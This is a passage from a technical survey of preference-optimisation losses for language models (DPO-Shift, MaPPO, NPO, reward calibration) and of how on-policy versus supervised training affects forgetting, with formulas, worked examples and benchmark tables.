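| 0.9 | 1.11 | −0.35 | −2.10 | +1.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| 0.04 | 25 | +0.94 | +1.34 | −0.40 |

When the preferred and rejected responses have equal weights, training lowers the probability of both. Giving the preferred response twice the weight raises its probability and lowers that of the rejected one, but the margin between them grows less than half as fast as with equal weights. When the penalty on the rejected response is very light, both probabilities rise, and the rejected response's rises faster.

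### Pushing the preferred response up harder

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down, each with strength $\beta c$, where $c$ shrinks as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. The added term pushes the preferred response up with constant strength $\lambda$, so the ratio of upward to downward push is $1+\lambda/(\beta c)$, which grows during training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the ratio is 2 at the start, when $c$ is 0.5, and 6 once $c$ has dropped to 0.1. By then, training mostly imitates the preferred response, and overlapping gradients can also raise the rejected response's probability.

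Chen and colleagues observed this in contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which combines a supervised term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. On Pythia models, the ratio tended to drift upwards and both responses became more likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiments, a supervised term did keep refusal rates from dropping.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

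$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\kappa\max(0,\,-\rho(y_w))]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If the preferred response has a log-ratio of −10 and the rejected one −30, the margin under DPO is 20. Under DPO-Positive with $\kappa = 1$, the margin is only 10, so the loss stays higher, and restoring the preferred response lowers the loss twice as fast.

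The ratio is $1+\kappa$ when the preferred response is below its reference probability and 1 when it is above. In the numerical example, $\kappa = 1$ gives the useful ratio of 2, while $\kappa = 10$ gives 11 and raises the probability of both responses until the preferred one is back at its reference level. The ratio then returns to 1, and the preferred response can start falling again. The loss therefore counteracts drops below the reference level, but a preferred response that has risen above that level can still lose the probability it gained.

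The floor may also be too high. If the preferred responses are a representative sample of the reference model's output, then by the averaging argument their mean log-ratio must fall once the policy changes. Keeping all of them at or above the old level would then prevent the policy from changing.

### Pushing the rejected response down more gently

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, reduces the penalty instead. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

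$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-f\,\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The ratio of the weights is $1/f$. A developer can keep $f$ constant for the whole run or steadily raise or lower it between a chosen minimum and 1.

Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same parameters. Leaving out positive factors that vary from pair to pair, the preferred log-probability ends up higher than under DPO by

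$$(1-f)\,g_+\cdot g_-$$

and a smoothed measure of how well the log-ratios rank the pairs changes by

$$(1-f)\left(g_+\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\right)$$

In the numerical example, the two factors that multiply $1-f$ are +1.5 and −2.5, so a lighter penalty helps the preferred response at the expense of the ranking. Yang and colleagues checked the signs on UltraFeedback test pairs, using a Llama 3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning. The first factor was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7 per cent, so most pairs involve this trade-off. But in more than a quarter of all pairs the gradients didn't overlap, so a lighter penalty doesn't help the preferred response and may reduce its gain.

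Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ fairly close to 1 to preserve most of the margin. In the example, $f = 0.9$ only slows the preferred response's fall, and $f$ must be two thirds or less to stop it. Whether a mild setting is enough depends on how strongly the gradients overlap. They report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in a direct comparison of answers and could also beat it on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B.

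DPO-Shift uses the same $f$ for every pair in a batch, whether the rejected response is nonsense or nearly as good as the preferred one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, let the penalty depend on the pair. They take scores for both responses from a source such as a reward model, scaled so that the gap $\Delta_r$ between them lies between 0 and 1, and put it where DPO-Shift has $f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\Delta_r\,\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

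A gap of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a gap near 0 almost removes the penalty. The name stands for maximum a posteriori preference optimization, because Lan and colleagues derive the loss by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probability by a prior built from the scores. They acknowledge that other priors would be acceptable. Their prior stays below 1 only while the rejected response's log-ratio is negative, so the Bayesian derivation is loose, and the formula is easier to justify by its effect on near-ties.

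The example question is how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both responses give the correct answer, 12 minutes, and differ only in wording. The reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91, so $\Delta_r$ is 0.04. The table shows the log-probabilities of the two responses.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
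| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

DPO made the preferred response extremely unlikely, while MaPPO made it about 50 times as likely as before. MaPPO still lowered the log-probability of the rejected response, which is also correct, by 278 nats. The penalty from this pair was very light, so most of that drop probably came from training on other pairs.

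Lan and colleagues report that replacing DPO with MaPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.24 to 30.56 per cent and the Arena-Hard score from 14.2 to 18.4. Protecting the preferred response may not account for all of this improvement, because MaPPO also uses the size of the quality gap in each pair, whereas DPO uses only which response won. A control with the quality scores shuffled between pairs would separate the two explanations.

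### Letting the penalty fade

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that drops the preferred half of the DPO loss. It improves on gradient ascent, an older method that lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text at every step. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent soon ruined the model. After one run that also included a loss to preserve other knowledge, the model answered a question about an author's name by repeating the syllable "narr".

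The trouble is that gradient ascent keeps pushing after a response has become extremely unlikely. NPO avoids this by keeping DPO's logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta\rho(y)}\big)\Big]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta} = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y)\big)$$

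The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.54 when the log-ratio reaches −10 and to 0.013 at −50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight no longer falls and the method becomes gradient ascent.

For logistic regression under certain conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, a test in which a model must forget invented authors, they report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half or more of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

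DPO's penalty also weakens, but only as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. If both have fallen to a log-ratio of −50, the margin is zero, so DPO still pushes the rejected response down as hard as it did at the start. An NPO-style penalty would have lost nearly 99 per cent of its strength by then, and with it most of its downward pull on the preferred response.

Some preference losses combine a fading penalty with a separate upward push. DIL-BCE, one of the losses in Chen and colleagues' comparison, is

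$$\log\big(1+e^{-\rho(y_w)}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{\rho(y_l)}\big)$$

The second term is half the NPO loss with $\beta = 1$. Each response's weight depends only on its own log-ratio, so the two weights can diverge during training. But separate weights don't guarantee a suitable ratio between them. DDRO, another loss of this kind, left the preferred and rejected responses badly balanced on Pythia-2.8B.

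### The disentanglement band

Two inequalities give the range of suitable ratios. For the preferred response not to fall,

$$d_w\|g_+\|^2 - d_l\,g_+\cdot g_- \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} \ge \frac{g_+\cdot g_-}{\|g_+\|^2}$$

and for the rejected response not to rise,

$$d_w\,g_+\cdot g_- - d_l\|g_-\|^2 \le 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} \le \frac{\|g_-\|^2}{g_+\cdot g_-}$$

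Both steps assume positive weights, and the second also assumes a positive dot product. If the dot product is zero or negative, any pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions.

Chen and colleagues call the range between the two limits the disentanglement band. They write it with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, $\cos\phi$:

$$\cos\phi\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\cos\phi}\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

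This is the same range, since $g_+\cdot g_-$ equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine. In the example, the lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine is 0.75, so both formulas give a range from 1.5 to about 2.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is below this range, so both responses become less likely. At a ratio of 1, the lower limit reduces to the gradient condition for likelihood displacement.

The band always contains at least one ratio, because a cosine can't exceed 1, but it can be very narrow. If the cosine in the example rose to 0.95 and the lengths stayed the same, the band would shrink to between 1.90 and 2.11. A fixed setting such as $f = 0.6$, which gives a ratio of 1.67, would fall inside the original band but below this one.

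DPO-PG, which did worse than DPO on open-ended answers but better on question-answering benchmarks, has a ratio exactly at the band's upper limit when the gradients overlap. At that limit, the rejected response's probability does not change. DPO-PG's results are therefore weak evidence about ratios nearer the middle of the band, which still lower that probability.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues aim for the middle of the band, because a ratio near either edge can easily slip out as the gradients change from batch to batch. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is

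$$r^* = \frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

which is 2 in the example. Their method, reward calibration, moves the ratio of an existing loss to this value:

1. Compute the two log-probabilities and the loss's own weights, which give the current ratio $r = d_w/d_l$.
2. Estimate the lengths of the two gradients. To save time, the program uses only the output layer, or the last adapter layers when training updates small added matrices instead of the full model.
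3. Average the logarithms of the weights and lengths over recent steps to reduce noise, and limit the correction so that the ratio stays inside the current batch's band.
4. Multiply the preferred gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divide the rejected gradient by the same number. The value of the loss doesn't change.

For DPO in the example, the multiplier is $\sqrt 2$, so the weights become 1.41 and 0.71. The preferred log-probability rises by 0.35 and the rejected one falls by 0.71. The margin grows by 1.06, about half as much as with equal weights.

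The two weighted gradients now have the same length, since $1.41\times 1 \approx 0.71\times 2$. Calibration keeps the longer gradient from dominating the update, so to first order the preferred response can't lose probability.

The extra calculation adds little training time for large models. Average training time rose from 11 hours to 11 hours 22 minutes for Mistral-7B with small adapters, and from 50 to 59 minutes for fully fine-tuned Pythia-410M.

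In most runs, calibration kept the ratio inside the band for more of the training, and preferred responses kept more of their probability. Calibration gives no guarantee for a whole run, because the inequalities describe a single small step. With CPO on Mistral-7B, for example, the probabilities of both responses still fell at the same time for short stretches, although the ratio was mostly inside the band.

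### Scores with and without calibration

Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback for one epoch and tested them on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table gives scores without and with calibration, averaged over four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the larger models. TI-DPO weights tokens by importance, and DIL-LSIF is another loss with separate terms.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
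|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| TI-DPO | 27.13 → 28.44 | 36.20 → 36.20 | 45.07 → 45.18 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 27.36 → 28.78 | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

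The two very large gains on Mistral-7B come from runs that failed without calibration. Calibrated DPO reached 36.44, only slightly above the 36.13 in the "Baseline" row, which is probably the model before preference training. When training lasted two epochs, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it.

A fault in the evaluation could explain part of the 12-point gain. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models got identical scores on three benchmarks, including 22.70 on ARC, a four-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25. Yet the DPO model solved 37.60 per cent of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, as many as the models that had not failed, while the DDRO model solved none. A model that can only guess at science questions would probably struggle with arithmetic too.

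The other changes on Mistral-7B are all below 0.4 points, while the averages for that model are uncertain by about 0.7 points, based on the standard errors that Chen and colleagues report for each benchmark. Most changes on Qwen2.5-7B are similarly small, but DIL-BCE gained 3.4 points on MMLU-Pro, which is hard to attribute to noise because that knowledge test has many questions.

Pythia-2.8B gives the best support for calibration, with gains of 1.3 to 2.3 points for five of the nine losses tested on it, but also the clearest counterexample. The two best uncalibrated averages came from DDRO, whose ratio lay visibly outside the band, and CPO, which often made both responses more likely. Calibrating DDRO brought its ratio closer to the middle but lowered its average by 1.35 points. A model therefore still has to be tested even if training preserves the preferred response and suppresses the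 rejected one, a goal that Chen and colleagues describe as "not universally optimal".

The comparison of open-ended answers used Pythia-2.8B models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. Calibration gave DPO a win rate of 70.56 per cent against the baseline, and with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figure was nearly the same. For DIL-BCE, which was already well balanced, the win rate was 51.43 per cent.

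### When the label is wrong or the pair is too narrow

All these losses protect whichever response is labelled as preferred. Suppose an annotator swaps the labels in the numerical example and marks the bad response as preferred. The preferred response now has the longer gradient, and the calibrated target ratio becomes 0.5. A calibrated step raises the bad response by 0.71 and lowers the good one by 0.35, the exact reverse of the correct update.

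Ordinary DPO would raise both responses in this case, the bad one by 2.50 and the good one by 0.50. It moves the margin further in the wrong direction than calibration does, but it doesn't lower the good response. Calibration removes the overlap's side effects, some of which help when the label is wrong.

Sparing the preferred response can also preserve a poor answer, even when the label is correct. If an annotator chooses between "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Auckland", the first is arguably better because Sydney is at least in Australia. But a loss that keeps the probability of "Sydney" high leaves less for "Canberra". DPO might have lowered the probability of both wrong answers, though it wouldn't have guaranteed an increase for "Canberra".

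MaPPO partly addresses this objection, since its scores provide information beyond the label. It does little to separate two responses with nearly equal scores, so a label that only reflects an annotator's taste does less harm. But only the gap between the scores enters the loss. Two bad responses with scores of 0.15 and 0.11 have the same gap as the two good printer answers, so MaPPO would protect the bad pair just as firmly. Its loss therefore ignores the absolute size of rewards, which is also Lan and colleagues' criticism of DPO.

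When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the gap is negative, outside the range that Lan and colleagues assume. Setting it to zero would remove the penalty on the rejected response but still raise the probability of the wrongly preferred one. In the online version of MaPPO, the reward model also picks the winner, so it can't disagree with the label, but any mistake it makes affects both the label and the gap.

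The loss does not protect good responses outside the pair. Suppose the gradient of a third response, a good paraphrase, has a dot product of 0.5 with $g_+$ and 1.5 with $g_-$. Its log-probability changes in proportion to $0.5\,d_w - 1.5\,d_l$, so it falls whenever the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is below 3. In the example, the rejected response falls only when the ratio is below 2.67, the upper end of the band, so every ratio that suppresses it also lowers the paraphrase.

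Chen and colleagues don't test calibration on deliberately mislabelled pairs. They suggest extending calibration to several responses per prompt, which would protect more good answers, and to training in which the model keeps producing new responses. Their general benchmarks can reveal broad damage, but not whether a particular preferred response deserved to be kept.

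## How is good behaviour outside the training examples lost?

A preference pair contains only two responses to one prompt. The model could write many other responses to that prompt, and it can do tasks that appear in no pair. The labels don't cover any of this behaviour, so a developer will notice its loss only by testing for it.

### Anchoring the model's original responses

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, used DPO to train Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to prefer literary answers. Before this training, when asked how much water to put into a melon to make a watermelon, the model answered that this is impossible because melons and watermelons are different fruits. Afterwards, it answered in verse and recommended a cup of water per pound of melon. It had learned the style but no longer corrected the false assumption in the question.

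Lee and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on ten different preferences, such as friendly, concise or academic answers. They found that "base responses", which the model wrote before this training, lost probability along with the rejected ones. They argue that DPO's implicit constraint didn't prevent this because DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair.

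Their remedy adds an anchor to the loss. For a base response $y_b$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

The anchor is zero while the base response is at least as likely as it was before training. If the response becomes less likely than that, the anchor pushes its probability back up with constant strength $\lambda$, which was 5 in the main experiments. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's own pushes never exceed a strength of 0.1, so the anchor, when active, is at least 50 times as strong.

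If base responses are random samples from the reference model, the averaging argument implies that the average anchor is at least $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Training to reduce the anchor therefore limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model on the training prompts.

The table shows Phi-3-mini's scores averaged over six preferences about style. DPO-Positive protects only the preferred response.

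| Test | Before | DPO | DPO-Positive | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 79.8 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Social common sense | 72.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Helpfulness | 84.7 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Harmlessness | 89.7 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 87.9 |

BAPO mostly kept the original scores, but DPO-Positive came close without using base responses. With Gemma-2B, BAPO scored at most 0.3 points higher than DPO. These results therefore give only modest support for anchoring base responses in particular.

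The anchor also preserves bad responses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a biased base model may pass its bias on to the trained one. If the base response names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the anchor counteracts the label that would correct it.

### Drift on the new task and losses elsewhere

The divergence that the anchor limits also predicts forgetting on unrelated tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

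Dozens of runs with different settings made it possible to compare models that were equally good at the new task. GRPO barely changed scores on the old benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp decline on the old benchmarks. OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

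To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it on two tasks together. One was to recognise items of clothing, and the other was to name any digit of the same parity as a handwritten digit, so every even digit was a right answer for a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

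The loss on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, measured only on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 per cent of the variation, compared with 93 per cent when the two distributions were swapped in the divergence. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

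Models can drift by very different amounts and still be equally accurate, as an invented question with two right answers shows.

| | Before | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Another right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| KL divergence from the old model | 0 | 0.31 nats | 0.83 nats |

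The divergence splits into two parts. If $a$ is the old accuracy and $b$ the new one, the first part is

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

which is 0.31 nats here. Every model that goes from 60 to 90 per cent must drift at least this far, so this part is the cost of the correction. The second model drifts a further 0.52 nats because it also swaps one right answer for the other, which does nothing for its accuracy.

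The comparison therefore needs models of equal accuracy, because a larger divergence might otherwise only mean that one model had corrected more mistakes. When two models are equally accurate on a question, correction requires the same divergence in both, so any difference comes from changes that the correction didn't need. This is only approximately true when the models match in average accuracy over many questions rather than on each one.

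GRPO tends towards the first model because it reinforces right answers that the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning tends towards whatever the labels contain, which may be a right answer the model seldom gave. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, on-policy training ends at the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. The proof measures closeness by KL divergence, with the new policy as the first argument, and assumes a kind of policy that neural networks don't generally provide.

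Two further experiments with the digits support the explanation. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the right answers were chosen to stay as close as possible to the old model's distribution. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement-learning results. The distribution of answers that the network learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. It remains unclear why drift on one task damages another.

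### Data from the model being trained

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy on the target task, then the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning method that uses the reward directly, without GRPO's comparison within a group.

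| Model and target task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
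| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Supervised training on Countdown also made Llama-3.1-8B worse at ordinary conversation. The model won 41.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval before training, none after supervised training, and 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the same task.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the two directions of KL divergence, measured between the model and an ideal policy rather than the old model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(ideal ‖ model), so the model must give some probability to everything in the ideal data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ ideal), so the model must avoid writing what the ideal policy wouldn't write. People usually expect reinforcement learning to forget more, because it can settle on one kind of behaviour and abandon the rest.

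A simulation with bell curves shows when this expectation fails. One target curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the policy was a single curve, it had to leave the old target to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new target had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under supervised training and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the policy consisted of two curves, overlap with the old target still fell by 0.12 under supervised training, while reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new target and left the other largely in place. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was very far away.

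The two research groups disagree about how well drift predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues recommend, estimated from 100 examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after one training run on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown with a divergence of 34.9. Divergence is summed over the tokens of a response, so values from different tasks may not be comparable.

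Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised training on its own right answers to MMLU questions, sampled before training, compared with 0.3 points after GRPO. The theory predicts little forgetting in this case, because such answers follow the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the old model. Yet the model also diverged from the old model about ten times as much as it did with GRPO. Chen and colleagues had kept at most five answers per question and gone through them twice, and repeated training on so small a sample may have pulled the model away from the full distribution.

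Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. This variant did as well as or better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target task, with little or no forgetting. It also takes less computation than sampling new answers at every step.

### Negative examples and forgetting

In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model generates its own training data, and training lowers the probability of wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods to separate the effects of these two differences.

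| | Right responses only | Right and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model being trained | REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Written by other models | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Forgetting depended on where the responses came from, and penalising wrong ones made little difference. SimPO's result is the most relevant to preference training because SimPO is a preference method and, like DPO on a fixed dataset, learned from other models' responses. But that result comes from one task and one model, and neither group tested DPO.

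The evidence from Chen and colleagues is less direct. In their REINFORCE runs, they gave wrong responses a reward of zero, so the reward itself didn't make those responses less likely. In their supervised runs with fresh answers, they discarded wrong responses. The models forgot little in both cases, which suggests that a model can keep its other abilities without negative examples.

Both groups reject an explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025) but describe it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai's group credits negative examples, while Chen and colleagues report that it credits a particular way of computing advantages.

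Negative sample reinforcement preserved rare solutions to mathematics problems when models were trained on mathematics. These findings don't contradict that result, because the experiments here measure what happens to subjects outside the training.

### What a KL penalty can protect

Adding a KL penalty to limit drift, and thereby forgetting, made little difference to GRPO in experiments by Chen and colleagues, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. GRPO caused little forgetting even without the penalty, apparently mainly because of on-policy sampling.

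A KL penalty also restrains corrections. Suppose the right answer, Canberra, earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The exact solution of the penalised problem multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 55. If Canberra starts with a probability of 0.30, it reaches 0.96. If the model is confident in Sydney and Canberra starts at 0.01, Canberra reaches only 0.36, so the model still usually gives the wrong answer.

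If the model is instead confident in Canberra and a faulty checker rewards Sydney, the probability of Sydney also rises only from 0.01 to 0.36. The penalty protects right answers and errors equally, as the entropy gate does in confident conflicts.

The penalty can still discourage needless change. In the exact solution, two answers with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, as in the first model of the earlier example. But training programs usually compute the penalty only on the training prompts, so it protects behaviour on other prompts indirectly at best. DPO's implicit constraint didn't prevent the loss of refusals even on the training prompts.

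### Right answers that training never samples

On-policy training can still lower the probability of correct answers outside the sample, as the comparison of positive and negative samples suggested. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even as the total probability of correct answers rises.

They use a simplified model in which each complete response is a single option with its own logit. With a reward of 1 for sampled right responses and 0 for everything else, the logit of response $i$ changes in proportion to

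$$p_i\,(R_i - S)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $R_i$ its reward and $S$ the total probability of the different right responses in the sample. An unsampled right response has $R_i = 0$, so the update treats it exactly like a wrong one.

Suppose A and B are right answers and C and D are wrong. The table shows one update of size 1 when the sample contains only A and C, and when it also contains B.

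| | Before | A and C sampled | A, B and C sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and right | 0.500 | 0.589 | 0.576 |
| B, rare and right | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.098 |
| C, wrong | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| D, wrong | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| All right answers | 0.600 | 0.676 | 0.675 |

When the sample doesn't include B, the model becomes more accurate, but B loses 13 per cent of its probability, the same proportion as the wrong answer D. This loss amounts to forgetting in a case where B's method would have worked and A's fails.

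The chance of such an update depends on the group size $N$. If $\mu$ is the probability of a right answer and $\tau$ that of the rare one, the group contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare one with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The chance that a group gives a training signal but doesn't include B is 40 per cent with two samples, 57 per cent with four, 43 per cent with eight and 3 per cent with 32. The risk is greatest for groups of intermediate size, because very small groups often give no training signal and large groups usually include B.

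F-GRPO reduces the update for questions the model already answers well. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group is correct, F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in the group by $(1-p)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ usually 0.5. When seven of eight responses are correct, the advantage of the wrong one shrinks from −2.65 to −0.94. The method doesn't identify the missing answer, which is unknown during training.

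Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and on three others covering science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The table shows average scores with one attempt and with 256 attempts per problem.

| Training (group size) | Maths, 1 | Maths, 256 | Other, 1 | Other, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO (2) | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
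| GRPO (8) | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO (32) | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
| GRPO (8), lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| GRPO (8), KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO (8) | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

Training with GRPO in groups of eight responses lowered the score at 256 attempts by 14.8 points on subjects outside the training data, although the score with one attempt rose. On-policy training can therefore damage other abilities without lowering single-attempt accuracy. F-GRPO recovered half of the loss, and the KL penalty recovered a little over a quarter.

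In mathematics, much of F-GRPO's benefit may come from smaller updates. Its score at 256 attempts was 6.2 points above ordinary GRPO's, but lowering the learning rate alone raised the score by 5.1 points. The KL penalty preserved more than F-GRPO did in mathematics, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the first attempt.

A drop at 256 attempts doesn't always mean that a model has lost alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models to solve mazes and accepted only one route for each. F-GRPO again did better than GRPO with many attempts, so at least some of the difference must come from problems that the GRPO models could no longer solve at all.

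### Old answers that the model can still rank

When a model stops giving an old answer, it may still know that this answer is better than the old alternatives. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measure this by splitting the loss on an old answer into two parts. If $S$ is the set of old answers and $y$ the right one,

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = -\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(S\mid x)} \;-\; \log p(S\mid x)$$

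The first part, confusion, is large when the model prefers the wrong old answer. The second, leakage, is large when the model gives most of the probability to words outside the set.

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.30 and all other words 0.10, and the review is positive. After training on another task, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. Confusion has dropped from 0.41 to 0.11 nats because the model now gives "positive" nine times the probability of "negative". Leakage has risen from 0.11 to 2.30 nats because most of the probability is now on other words, so the model will rarely output "positive".

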